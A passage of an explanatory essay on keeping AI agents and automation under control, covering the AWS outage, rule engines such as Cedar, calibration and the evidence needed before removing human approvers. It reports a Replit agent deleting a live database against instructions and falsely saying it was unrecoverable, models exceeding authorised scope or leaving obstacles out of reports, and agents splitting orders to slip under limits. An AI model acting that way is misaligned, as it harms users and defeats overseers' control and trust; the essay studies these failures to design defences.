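A human approver would probably not have prevented this. Someone approving the slow Enactor's plan at the start would have seen that it was newer than the one in use, and the approval would then have gone out of date just as the check did. AWS also maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for services like DynamoDB, too many for people to approve each update.

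But AWS needed people to restore the service. The trouble began at 11:48 p.m. Engineers traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Another system then had to renew its connections to a large number of servers, and the renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted selected machines, and the system recovered by 5:28 a.m. Other services had problems until 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after the trouble began.

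Afterwards, AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. A company that removes approvers may therefore still need engineers who understand the system well enough to run it without the automation. Those engineers will find it harder to keep their skills up if the automation rarely fails, as Bainbridge warned in 1983.

### An agent that could delete live data

The AWS software followed its rules exactly, but an agent may also ignore an instruction. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an application. By his account, he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

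Lemkin's instruction did not remove the agent's ability to delete the database. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones. An agent with access only to a development database can still ignore an instruction, but it cannot delete live records. If Lemkin had believed the false statement about recovery, it could have done more lasting damage than the deletion.

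### Official guidance on industrial control

In December 2025, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises companies that run power stations, waterworks and other critical infrastructure. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, led the work with its Australian counterpart.

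The agencies' guidance is firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems. Language models can produce plausible but false information, and AI systems in general may be too slow to meet strict control deadlines. The agencies associate language models mainly with the business side of a company, where they might work on data exported from the plant. They recommend sending data out to an AI system without giving it permanent access to the plant's network, so that an attacker who takes over the AI cannot use it to enter that network.

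For AI in general, CISA and its partners advise companies to limit active control without a human in the loop. They also recommend being able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that trigger the switch when the AI performs badly. Operators should keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or a machine's vibration.

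The staged handover at Yokkaichi shows that this advice allows autonomy. But the agencies also warn that when AI directly controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. That is a reason not to rely on a supervisor alone, and the agencies recommend using safety thresholds and readings from other sensors to prompt a person to intervene.

### When switching off is not safe

These recommendations work best where the process can stop. A boiler's safety system can close the fuel valve, and a relief valve can release any pressure that the remaining heat creates. Once the boiler has cooled, it can stay off for a week while engineers look for the fault. The company loses production, but nobody has to make another decision quickly.

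If a payment network stops, shops can't take cards and travellers can't buy fuel. Some money may have left one account without reaching another. A single company's payments department can stop more safely, because it can usually hold a supplier's invoice for a day.

The AWS outage also showed that a default that is safe for one part of a system can be unsafe for the whole system. AWS's load balancers, which spread requests across many servers, automatically stop using a server that fails a health check. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and 700 requests arrive each second. Removing three faulty servers leaves just enough capacity. Removing a fourth leaves capacity for only 600, and the service starts to fail.

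During the outage, some health checks failed on healthy servers because network settings had not yet reached new machines. The automation took healthy capacity out of service, and some customers' remaining servers could not carry the load. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy servers back. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove in this way.

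A payment network can restrict what it does instead of stopping. Suppose a bank's fraud-detection software fails. Accepting a payment of amount *A* without a check costs the bank *q* × *A* on average, where *q* is the share of payments that are fraudulent. Refusing it costs €1 in fees and goodwill if the customer is honest. Accepting is cheaper when

*q* × *A* < (1 − *q*) × €1

If 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, the bank should accept payments below about €199 and refuse larger ones. If criminals notice the failure and the fraudulent share rises to 2%, the threshold falls to €49. The bank won't know the new share at first, because customers report fraud days later, so it needs to decide in advance the total amount it will accept without checks.

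## Checks that do not depend on the deciding system

The float switch protects the tank from a faulty controller because it works in a different way, takes its own reading and can stop the pump whatever the controller does. A check on an agent needs the same three properties to be independent. It must use a different method from the agent's, so that it doesn't repeat the agent's reasoning. It must get its information from a different source, so that one misread email can't mislead both. And the agent must be unable to edit the check's rules, skip the check or overrule its result.

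A check can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a supermarket chain's agent is about to place a $45,000 order with a supplier.

| Check on the order | Different method? | Different information? | Outside the agent's control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent rereads the order | No | No | Yes, if it runs separately |
| A manager reads the agent's summary | Yes | No | Partly, because the agent writes the summary |
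| Software checks whether the agent marked the order urgent | Yes | No | No |
| Software compares the amount with a limit | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Software looks up the supplier in a register | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't edit the register |

The manager's check is less independent than the lookup, even though the manager is a person, because it relies on the agent's summary. If the agent has misread the contract, the summary will repeat the mistake. The amount needs no second source, because the software checks the same figure it will send to the supplier. The urgent mark is a claim about outside circumstances, and it may be wrong because the agent made a mistake or a supplier planted the idea in an email.

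CrowdStrike's validator failed the information test because it relied on the same wrong definition as the file it was checking. Finance departments apply the third test when they stop one clerk from requesting, approving and making the same payment.

### One order from proposal to reversal

The $45,000 order comes from *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), which tests an agent under a rule that a person must approve any order above $10,000. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes the controls a purchasing agent needs between a request and an order. A full design could combine these controls as follows; the weekly cap is invented.

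1. The agent logs in with its own narrow credentials. It can read catalogues, contracts and stock records, and it can propose an order. It can't make payments, edit the supplier register or reach the purchasing system directly.
2. A rule engine, a program that allows or refuses each request according to written rules, receives the proposal. The supplier is in the register, but the amount is above $10,000, so the engine won't place the order without approval.
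3. A ledger adds up what the agent has recently committed the company to buy. The cap is $200,000 a week and the agent has used $130,000, so the ledger reserves $45,000 and leaves $25,000.
4. The software refers the order to a manager. It displays the order itself, beside the contract price and the stock level from the company's own records. The manager approves this exact order.
5. Just before sending the order, the software checks the approval and the supplier register again. It attaches a unique reference so that a second attempt can't place a second order.
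6. The software reads the order back from the purchasing system and compares it with the one the manager approved.
7. If the two differ, the software cancels the order, releases the reserved money and alerts the manager.

If the manager doesn't respond in time, the proposal lapses and the ledger releases the money. This default is safe only while the shops have stock.

Checking the register a second time in step 5 prevents a failure that Koch and Wellbrock describe, in which an agent uses an out-of-date supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a firm that the company hasn't approved. The company has a list of approved suppliers, but no software checks it when the order goes out.

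Koch and Wellbrock also list the minimum evidence a company should keep for each such action: the authority under which the agent acted, the version of the rule that applied, the state of the records at the time, the exact order, the approval and the order number in the outside system. In another of their examples, the software records that someone approved a purchase but not who did. The purchase may have been sensible, but the company can't later show that the right person approved it.

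### Rule engines for agents

In March 2026, AWS made a rule engine of this kind, called Policy, generally available in AgentCore, its service for agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts the agent's requests to use its tools and checks each one against the customer's rules before allowing or refusing it. The gateway runs outside the agent's code. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises customers to treat the language model as "an untrusted actor", because it can confidently invent harmful actions and can follow text in a document as if it were a command.

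Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. One rule permits an agent to approve a routine renewal if the household's income hasn't changed and the model's confidence is at least 0.92. A second rule forbids the agent from approving any case in which income has changed. Cedar denies any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any that permit it.

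With only these two rules, the second has no effect, because the first already excludes households whose income has changed. The second becomes useful when someone adds another permission, say for all applicants over 70, and forgets to exclude those whose income has changed.

The supermarket chain could write three rules for its orders:

- permit an order of $10,000 or less
- permit an order that a manager has approved
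- forbid an order to a supplier that isn't in the register

The engine refuses the $45,000 order unless the manager has approved it and the supplier is in the register. But the agent could split the purchase into five orders of $9,000, and the engine would permit each one. InfoQ (2026) explains that Cedar evaluates one request at a time and can't describe a sequence of requests.

AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar for writing rules about sequences of actions. An example rule in its documentation allows an agent to transfer money only to an account that a lookup returned within the past hour. Similar rules could require a stock check before an order or limit how often the agent may order.

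According to AWS, these rules can use only the history within a defined session. A cap that covers several sessions or agents therefore belongs in a shared ledger, as in step 3. AWS's *Temporal policies* adds that the gateway and everything it controls must be in the same account and region, and that the rules apply only if the request includes an access token. A company that moves its purchasing software to another region could therefore lose this protection even if its rules stay the same.

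The gateway protects the purchasing system, provided that the agent has no other route to it. Hiding the rules from the agent adds little protection, because an agent that fails to place a $45,000 order can try $9,000 and learn from the result, although AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) stresses that an agent can't reason its way around rules it can't see. A string of refusals followed by a smaller request is also worth an alert.

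### What a formal proof can establish

A formal proof about the chain's rules covers every possible order, not just the thousand samples the chain might test. InfoQ notes that automated reasoning relies on Cedar giving the same answer to the same request, regardless of what happened before.

Suppose the chain wants to be certain that no order above $10,000 can go through without approval. For every request *r*, this must hold:

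if the rules permit *r*, then amount(*r*) ≤ $10,000 or a manager has approved *r*

A program called a solver searches for a counterexample, which here is an order above $10,000 that the rules permit without approval. With the three rules above, none exists, because each rule that permits an order requires it either to be $10,000 or less or to have approval. Suppose someone then adds a fourth rule that permits any urgent order, so that shops can replace broken freezers quickly. The solver finds a counterexample, an unapproved $45,000 order that the agent has marked urgent. The sample orders would miss this if none was both large and urgent.

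The same kind of analysis can find rules that have no effect. Bandara and colleagues gave their agents both the rule about orders above $10,000 and a general rule that a person must confirm every irreversible action, including any purchase order. The general rule makes the $10,000 rule redundant, since even a $50 order needs confirmation. A solver can detect the overlap, but someone at the company has to decide whether the agent should be able to place small orders alone.

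A proof can't show that the rule is right or that its inputs are true. The $10,000 limit may be far too high for a small shop, and an approved supplier stays in the register even if a criminal has taken over its email account. Some inputs are uncertain judgements. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), AgentCore's rules can use the results of filters for harmful content or sensitive information. A proof can establish that the engine refuses every request the filter flags, but the filter may miss some that it should flag.

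Managers usually write their rules in ordinary language, and translating them into formal language can change their meaning. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an AI tool that translates them. Suppose a manager writes that no supplier may receive more than $10,000 without approval. The tool could apply the limit to each order, each week or all orders together. All three versions are valid rules, and a solver could prove that the engine follows any of them. The manager can check the tool's interpretation by asking whether five $9,000 orders to the same supplier would go through.

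### Rules in the model's reasoning

Bandara and colleagues put the rules in the agent's instructions instead. Before each important action, the agent reviews the rules and judges whether the action complies, then proceeds, changes its plan or refers the decision to a person. They argue that people follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them than when someone else enforces them, and they expect the same of agents. They also argue that an agent that understands why a rule exists can apply it to cases its author didn't foresee.

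The researchers tested this on four purchasing tasks, ten times each with different wording.

| Task | Correct response | Correct decisions | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 | 0.4 seconds |
| Place the $45,000 order | Refer to a person | 9 of 10 | 0.7 seconds |
| Contact a supplier that isn't in the register | Choose one that is | 9 of 10 | 0.9 seconds |
| Replace a supplier during a disruption | Refer to a person | 10 of 10 | 0.6 seconds |

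In one of the ten runs with the $45,000 order, the agent retrieved the right rules and recognised the conflict, but its decision still broke them. With ten runs, the true failure rate could be below 1% or above 40%. A rule engine that compared the amount with $10,000 would have stopped the order every time.

The agent never referred a case unnecessarily, but only the first task tested whether it would let a permitted action go ahead. Even with no mistakes in ten runs, the false-refusal rate could still be as high as about a quarter.

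Bandara and colleagues conclude that rules in the agent's reasoning produce more consistent compliance than outside enforcement, but they didn't test an outside rule engine on the same tasks. They present the unregistered supplier as an example of the agent applying a rule to an unforeseen case, since the supplier's name came from a deliberately misleading message. But a lookup in the register would have ruled out that supplier however the message described it. The agent's reasoning added only the choice of a suitable replacement. The analogy with people is also weak, as the researchers partly concede, because the model doesn't internalise the rules. It reads them afresh in each session, and a hostile message can lead it to treat a forbidden action as allowed. The researchers recommend adding a deterministic enforcement layer where a company needs certainty.

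How reliably a model stays within its limits can also change from one version to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, partly because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That version performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blogger's review of OpenAI's safety report. A company that relies on the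 model to observe a spending limit would have to test it again after every update, whereas a rule engine would enforce the same limit on all four models.

Other researchers have built systems that intervene while an agent runs. According to Bandara and colleagues' summary, AgentSpec enforces written rules from outside the model, prevents more than 90% of unsafe code executions and adds only milliseconds of delay. If each check took 10 milliseconds, the checks would add half a second to a 50-step task, while 50 rounds of reasoning at an average of 0.65 seconds would add about 33 seconds. Either delay is acceptable for a purchase order, but only the shorter one would suit a card payment.

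Koch and Wellbrock summarise two systems that rely more on judgement. ToolSafe checks an agent's steps before the agent takes them and gives it feedback. It reduced harmful tool use by 65% on average, and agents under attack from hidden instructions completed more of their legitimate tasks. ShieldAgent checks sequences of actions against explicit policies. It caught 90.1% of the violations in its own benchmark.

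A high block rate can hide many false refusals, since a system that refused everything would block every unsafe action. ToolSafe's result is reassuring because legitimate work also improved. The figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which system is best. AgentSpec's rules presumably let some unsafe code through because nobody had written a rule for it. Enforcing rules outside the model makes them reliable but doesn't stop unsafe actions that no rule covers.

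The two approaches work well together because an agent that considers the rules will make fewer forbidden requests and can look for an acceptable alternative, while the gateway stops any it still makes. The gateway must still check the action itself. Koch and Wellbrock cite a finding by Cartagena and Teixeira that models trained to refuse harmful requests in words don't reliably avoid the corresponding actions when they have tools.

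### Undoing an order

Bandara and colleagues' general rule treats every purchase order as irreversible. A company can often cancel an order, but cancelling gets more expensive with time. The costs below for the $45,000 order are invented.

| When the company finds the mistake | What it has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | Cancel before the supplier starts work | $0 |
| Within two days | Pay a 10% cancellation fee | $4,500 |
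| After delivery | Return the goods and pay 25% for transport and restocking | $11,250 |
| After paying a supplier that then disappears | Try to recover the money | Up to $45,000 |

An order is reversible in practice only if

time to find the mistake + time to cancel < time until cancellation becomes expensive

Software can compare an order with the approved version in a second, so it can cancel an order for the wrong amount while cancelling is still free. It may take weeks to discover that the shops didn't need the goods, and by then they have arrived. A right to cancel therefore protects the company against a clerical error much better than against a bad forecast. To limit the loss from a bad forecast, the company could order $15,000 of goods now and keep the right to cancel two later deliveries of the same size, though the supplier may charge more for this.

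A company can also allow time to cancel an order by waiting an hour before sending it. The delay is useful only if the order is checked during that hour. For example, software could look for a duplicate order from another department, or the shop's manager could receive a message and object.

Reversals need limits too. An agent that can cancel any order can leave a shop without milk, and a cancellation may be hard to undo if the supplier has sold the goods to someone else. A hasty reversal can also make matters worse, as when Knight's engineers removed the new code from seven working servers. The chain could let the software cancel only orders that it has just placed and that don't match their approvals, and leave other cancellations to a person.

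### Escalation by confidence

Under the $10,000 limit, an order goes to a person because of its size. AWS's food-assistance example also uses the model's confidence to decide which cases to refer. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often decisions with that score are correct, so about 92 of every 100 decisions scored 0.92 are correct.

Calibration is a property of a group of decisions. A model that is right 92% of the time and scores every decision 0.92 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which decisions to review because they don't separate the likely errors from the rest.

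Suppose a company has a calibrated score for 10,000 decisions.

| Score | Decisions | Share wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 6,000 | 0.5% | 30 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 2,500 | 3% | 75 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 75 |
| Below 0.90 | 500 | 20% | 100 |

If the company refers every decision scored below 0.99, people review 4,000 decisions and 30 errors go through unreviewed. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 saves 2,500 reviews but lets another 75 errors through, or one for every 33 reviews saved. Lowering it to 0.90 saves 1,000 more reviews and lets through another 75 errors, or one for every 13 reviews saved. The company can stop lowering the threshold when an extra error would cost more than the reviews saved.

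That point depends on the stakes. By the earlier break-even rule, a review pays when the score is below

1 − k / (c × L)

Suppose a review costs $30 (*k*) and the reviewer catches 60% of errors (*c*). If a mistake in the $45,000 order would cost $4,500 (*L*), the threshold is about 0.989. If a mistake in a small order would cost $50, the threshold is zero, and no review is worthwhile. A single threshold of 0.92 would let the large order through at a score of 0.95, although reviewing it would prevent an average loss of $135. It would also send many small orders to reviewers when they aren't worth reviewing.

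A case that scores exactly 0.92, AWS's threshold, has an 8% chance of being wrong if the score is calibrated. AWS notes that states face financial penalties when their error rate for the programme exceeds 6%. The error rate across all the cases the agent approves could still be well below 6% if most of them score much higher, but a state would have to measure this. AWS also recommends sending denials to a person, however confident the model is, which protects families from wrongly losing their benefits.

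Calibration can disappear when conditions change. Suppose several suppliers start quoting prices per box instead of per item. The agent misreads the new price lists with as much confidence as before, and the error rate among its most confident decisions rises from 0.5% to 4%. The company still refers 4,000 decisions, so a manager who watches only the number of referrals won't notice that unreviewed errors have risen from 30 to 240.

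To notice the change, the company has to check some decisions that the agent was confident about. In a random sample of 200, it would expect to find one error before the change and eight after. AWS says its evaluation tools score decisions against the correct answers and can detect such a change within days. Such scoring is possible for prices, which someone can compare with the suppliers' lists, but not for the number of freezers a shop needed.

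The score may also fail all three tests of independence, because the agent produces it. If the gateway accepts the agent's score without checking it, a proof that the gateway refuses everything below 0.92 gives very little assurance. A separate statistical model that predicts errors from past outcomes, using facts such as the age of the supplier's account, is more independent, but it will still be unreliable for a kind of error that hasn't happened before.

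### Decisions that rules can't settle

Critics of rule engines object that buying takes judgement, which nobody can write down in full. Koch and Wellbrock offer a test for deciding which requirements software can enforce while an agent runs. The software must be able to observe the relevant event in time, the rule must be free of serious ambiguity, and intervening must reduce the risk without defeating the task. If a requirement fails this test but the company can reconstruct the event from its records, people can check compliance afterwards. The test gives these results for the supermarket chain.

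| Requirement | Can software settle it before the order goes out? | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|
| Order only from approved suppliers | Yes | Deciding which suppliers to approve |
| Get approval above $10,000 | Yes | Setting the limit and reviewing the order |
| Stay within the weekly cap | Yes, if every order passes through the ledger | Setting the cap |
| Be able to reconstruct every order | Partly, by refusing orders with missing records | Checking that the records are good enough |
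| Order a sensible quantity | Partly, with a maximum based on past sales | Judging promotions, new products and unusual weather |
| Treat suppliers fairly | No | Deciding what is fair and reviewing past choices |

Only the first three requirements can be fully specified, and even those contain a judgement that someone made earlier. Rules can still identify the orders that need judgement and hold them until a person has reviewed them. Nobody can write a complete rule for a sensible quantity of ice cream, but the chain can easily refer any order for more than twice last year's sales to a person.

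A rule written too broadly does harm. In another of Koch and Wellbrock's examples, a company blocks every supplier outside its catalogue and so prevents a legitimate emergency purchase. The rule needs an exception that requires more evidence than the agent marking the order as urgent. For example, the chain could let the agent buy outside the catalogue if a temperature sensor confirms that a freezer has failed and the order is below $3,000.

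### Limits and the overloaded approver

Limits this tight can save review time without speeding up large purchases, so advocates of autonomy can object that they remove most of the benefit. Suppose the limit is $10,000 and the chain places 900 orders a month below it, averaging $2,000, and 100 above it, averaging $45,000. The agent handles 90% of the orders without approval, but these make up only 29% of the spending. If each review takes ten minutes, the chain still saves 150 hours a month, but it gains almost nothing if it wanted faster decisions on large purchases.

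Developers face a similar trade-off when they train a model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to leave tasks unfinished but more likely to continue without permission. Limits set outside the agent make this trade-off easier for a company, because they can let the agent search hard for a cheaper supplier but prevent it from placing the order. A persistent agent may also search for gaps in the limits, so the limits need to be more complete than for an agent that gives up easily.

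A stronger objection is that referrals overload the approver again. Suppose a reviewer receives 9 referrals an hour and can handle 20 ordinary cases an hour. By the queueing formula used earlier, the average time to a decision is about five and a half minutes. But referred cases are harder. If they take twice as long, the reviewer can handle only 10 an hour, and the average time rises to an hour.

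Trouble also tends to produce many referrals at once. Bandara and colleagues' rules require a person to review every change of supplier during a disruption, whatever its value. If this raises referrals from 9 to 12 an hour and the reviewer can clear 10, the queue grows by 2 cases an hour until someone helps or the disruption ends. The reviewer is then under the most pressure to click "approve" at the time when the agent's experience is least relevant.

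The chain can plan for this by keeping a second reviewer on call and reviewing the orders with the largest expected losses first. It can also let the smallest referred orders go through without review, up to a fixed total, and let the rest wait or lapse. It shouldn't raise the limits automatically to clear the queue, because that would give the agent more freedom when its decisions are least reliable. AWS says its rules about sequences can instead narrow an agent's permissions when a person is no longer engaged. The narrower permissions could still let an agent that restocks food repeat last week's orders from the usual suppliers, which would keep most shelves filled while the new cases wait.

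## How much evidence would justify removing the approver

Every referred order takes a manager's time, so the supermarket chain will eventually want to raise its $10,000 limit or drop it. It would then have to trust the agent as a whole instead of checking each large order, and its main evidence would be the agent's record.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose someone has checked all *n* of an agent's decisions and found none wrong. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the decisions are independent, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that fails 1% of the time would make 300 correct decisions in a row only about 5% of the time, and a worse agent would do so less often. After 300 correct decisions, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

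For any other *n*, the bound is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it to estimate the highest likely risk of a side effect that did not occur in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

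By this rule, 30,000 decisions without a failure put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. If a failure costs $10 million, the expected loss could be as high as $1,000 per decision. The true figure may be far lower, but 30,000 decisions are too few to show that.

One failure in 30,000 decisions raises the bound to about 1 in 6,300, and five raise it to about 1 in 2,900. *CORE-RL* (2026), which calculates required sample sizes for learned controllers, notes that the evidence needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the highest acceptable rate.

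The decisions must also be independent. If 30,000 invoices come from 300 suppliers and the agent treats every invoice from a supplier the same way, the record contains closer to 300 independent decisions than 30,000.

How many clean decisions a company needs depends on what the approver contributes. By the earlier break-even rule, a review that costs *k* and catches a share *c* of errors costing *L* each stops paying when the failure rate falls below *k*/(*c* × *L*). To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the company needs about

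*n* = 3 × *c* × *L* / *k*

clean decisions. The table assumes a $2 review that catches half of the errors.

| Cost of a failure | Clean decisions needed | Time at 10,000 decisions a month |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 375 | About a day |
| $25,000 | 18,750 | About two months |
| $10 million | 7.5 million | About 62 years |

A hard limit that cuts the largest possible loss from $10 million to $25,000 cuts the evidence needed by a factor of 400. The limit has to apply to the total loss, not just to each payment. The company has to test the limit too, but testing a program that compares two numbers is much easier than testing an agent.

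### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before companies had AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running around the clock, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure.

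Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. If a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After one clean year, the chance of a second is 50%, and the chance of nine more is 10%.

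Knowing who built the system, and how, provides only limited evidence that it will work. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success in the next at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. The same formula gives an expected failure rate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean decisions, about a third of the 95% bound. For the $10 million loss, a company willing to rely on this average would need 2.5 million clean decisions instead of 7.5 million, which is still too many to be feasible.

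Systems that make decisions rarely but that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their standard. A system receiving one input a month would need 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because they rarely work in real time, but many back-office decisions are of this kind. If an agent takes a minute to process an invoice, a thousand copies could process 7.5 million test invoices in about five days.

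Somebody would still have to know the right answer to each test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that when tests are easy to simulate, the doubt shifts to the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that decides which answers are correct. The test cases must also resemble real ones. If none of the 7.5 million invoices contains a hidden instruction from a fraudster, the tests don't show how the agent would respond to one. Fraudsters also look for cases where the agent fails, so the failure rate on ordinary invoices doesn't apply to fraudulent ones.

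### Why average accuracy misleads

Many evaluations report only the share of test cases an agent gets right. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes clearing an agent for use if it passes at least 95% of its simulated tests. If the agent passes 95 of 100, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The pass rate also counts a misspelt note the same as a payment to the wrong account.

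An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on each of ten tasks, while another always succeeds on nine of them and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%. A company can give the second agent the nine tasks and keep the tenth for a clerk, but it can't split the tasks this way with the first agent, which could fail on any of them.

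The two agents differ on pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. With 20 attempts, the first agent scores 0.9^20, or 12%, and the second scores 90%. A similar measure, pass@*k*, counts a task as solved if at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds. That makes sense in programming, where a test can identify the attempt that worked, but a failed attempt at a payment may already have moved the money.

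In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunding an order, changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each agent attempted every task 20 times, and a program checked the final records for missing, wrong or extra changes.

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks completed on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
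| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher average success rate than GPT-6 Astra, but it completed fewer than half as many tasks on every attempt as Astra did. A company that chose by average success would pick the less dependable model. A model's results can also vary widely between attempts at the same task. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

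The customers were simulated and the records invented, so a company shouldn't expect the same rates in its own work. Even 20 successes out of 20 are limited evidence about any one task, since an agent that fails at it 14% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20 attempts.

Other kinds of work show the same gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores fell by half to two-thirds when the agents had to succeed on all three attempts instead of at least one. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes repeated runs in which 24 tasks succeeded at least once but only 12 succeeded every time. Some results improved on repetition and others worsened, so the average hardly changed. Getting the same score on a repeated benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent is consistent.

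### Consistency, robustness and predictability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency and three other aspects of reliability in 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, using a general-assistant benchmark and a customer-service benchmark.

| Aspect | How the researchers measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low in all models |
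| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Confidence matched average success better in recent models, but didn't reliably separate successes from failures |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate their severity | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

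To score consistency on a task, they used

(2 × share of runs that succeed − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four of them scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately in customer service and barely in the general tasks. They left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. They conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable acting on its own.

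Greater accuracy may eventually make agents reliable, since an agent that is always right is necessarily consistent, and one that succeeds 99% of the time on every task would score 0.96 for consistency. The models in the study were far less accurate than that. The evidence is narrow, though. The customer-service benchmark had only 26 usable tasks, the researchers tried one agent design on each benchmark, and developers have released stronger models since. The researchers also excluded deliberate attacks, which matter a great deal for payments.

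A company can easily test the agent's sensitivity to rewording by sending it the same request in several forms, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", and checking whether the outcome changes.

### A trial in stages

A company can give an agent some authority before it has gathered all its evidence, starting with decisions where mistakes do little harm and extending that authority as the evidence accumulates. For a company that receives 10,000 invoices a month, a trial might run like this.

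| Stage | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Decides on every invoice but pays nothing | Clerks decide as usual, and an auditor investigates disagreements and a sample of agreements |
| Small cases | Pays invoices up to €500 from established suppliers, after a one-day hold | An auditor checks a random 10%, and clerks handle the rest of the invoices |
| Wider use | Pays invoices up to a hard limit | An auditor checks a random 2%, and clerks approve unusual cases |

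In shadow mode, the clerks should decide without seeing the agent's answer. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which proposes similar stages, bases promotion partly on how often people correct the agent, but acknowledges that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Deciding first avoids this problem, but the auditor still has to sample cases where the clerk and the agent agree, because both may have misread the email.

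Shadow mode doesn't show what happens once the agent acts. The agent never has to deal with a payment that times out, and suppliers can't learn what it will let through. The second stage tests this with small sums, and the one-day hold leaves time to stop a payment.

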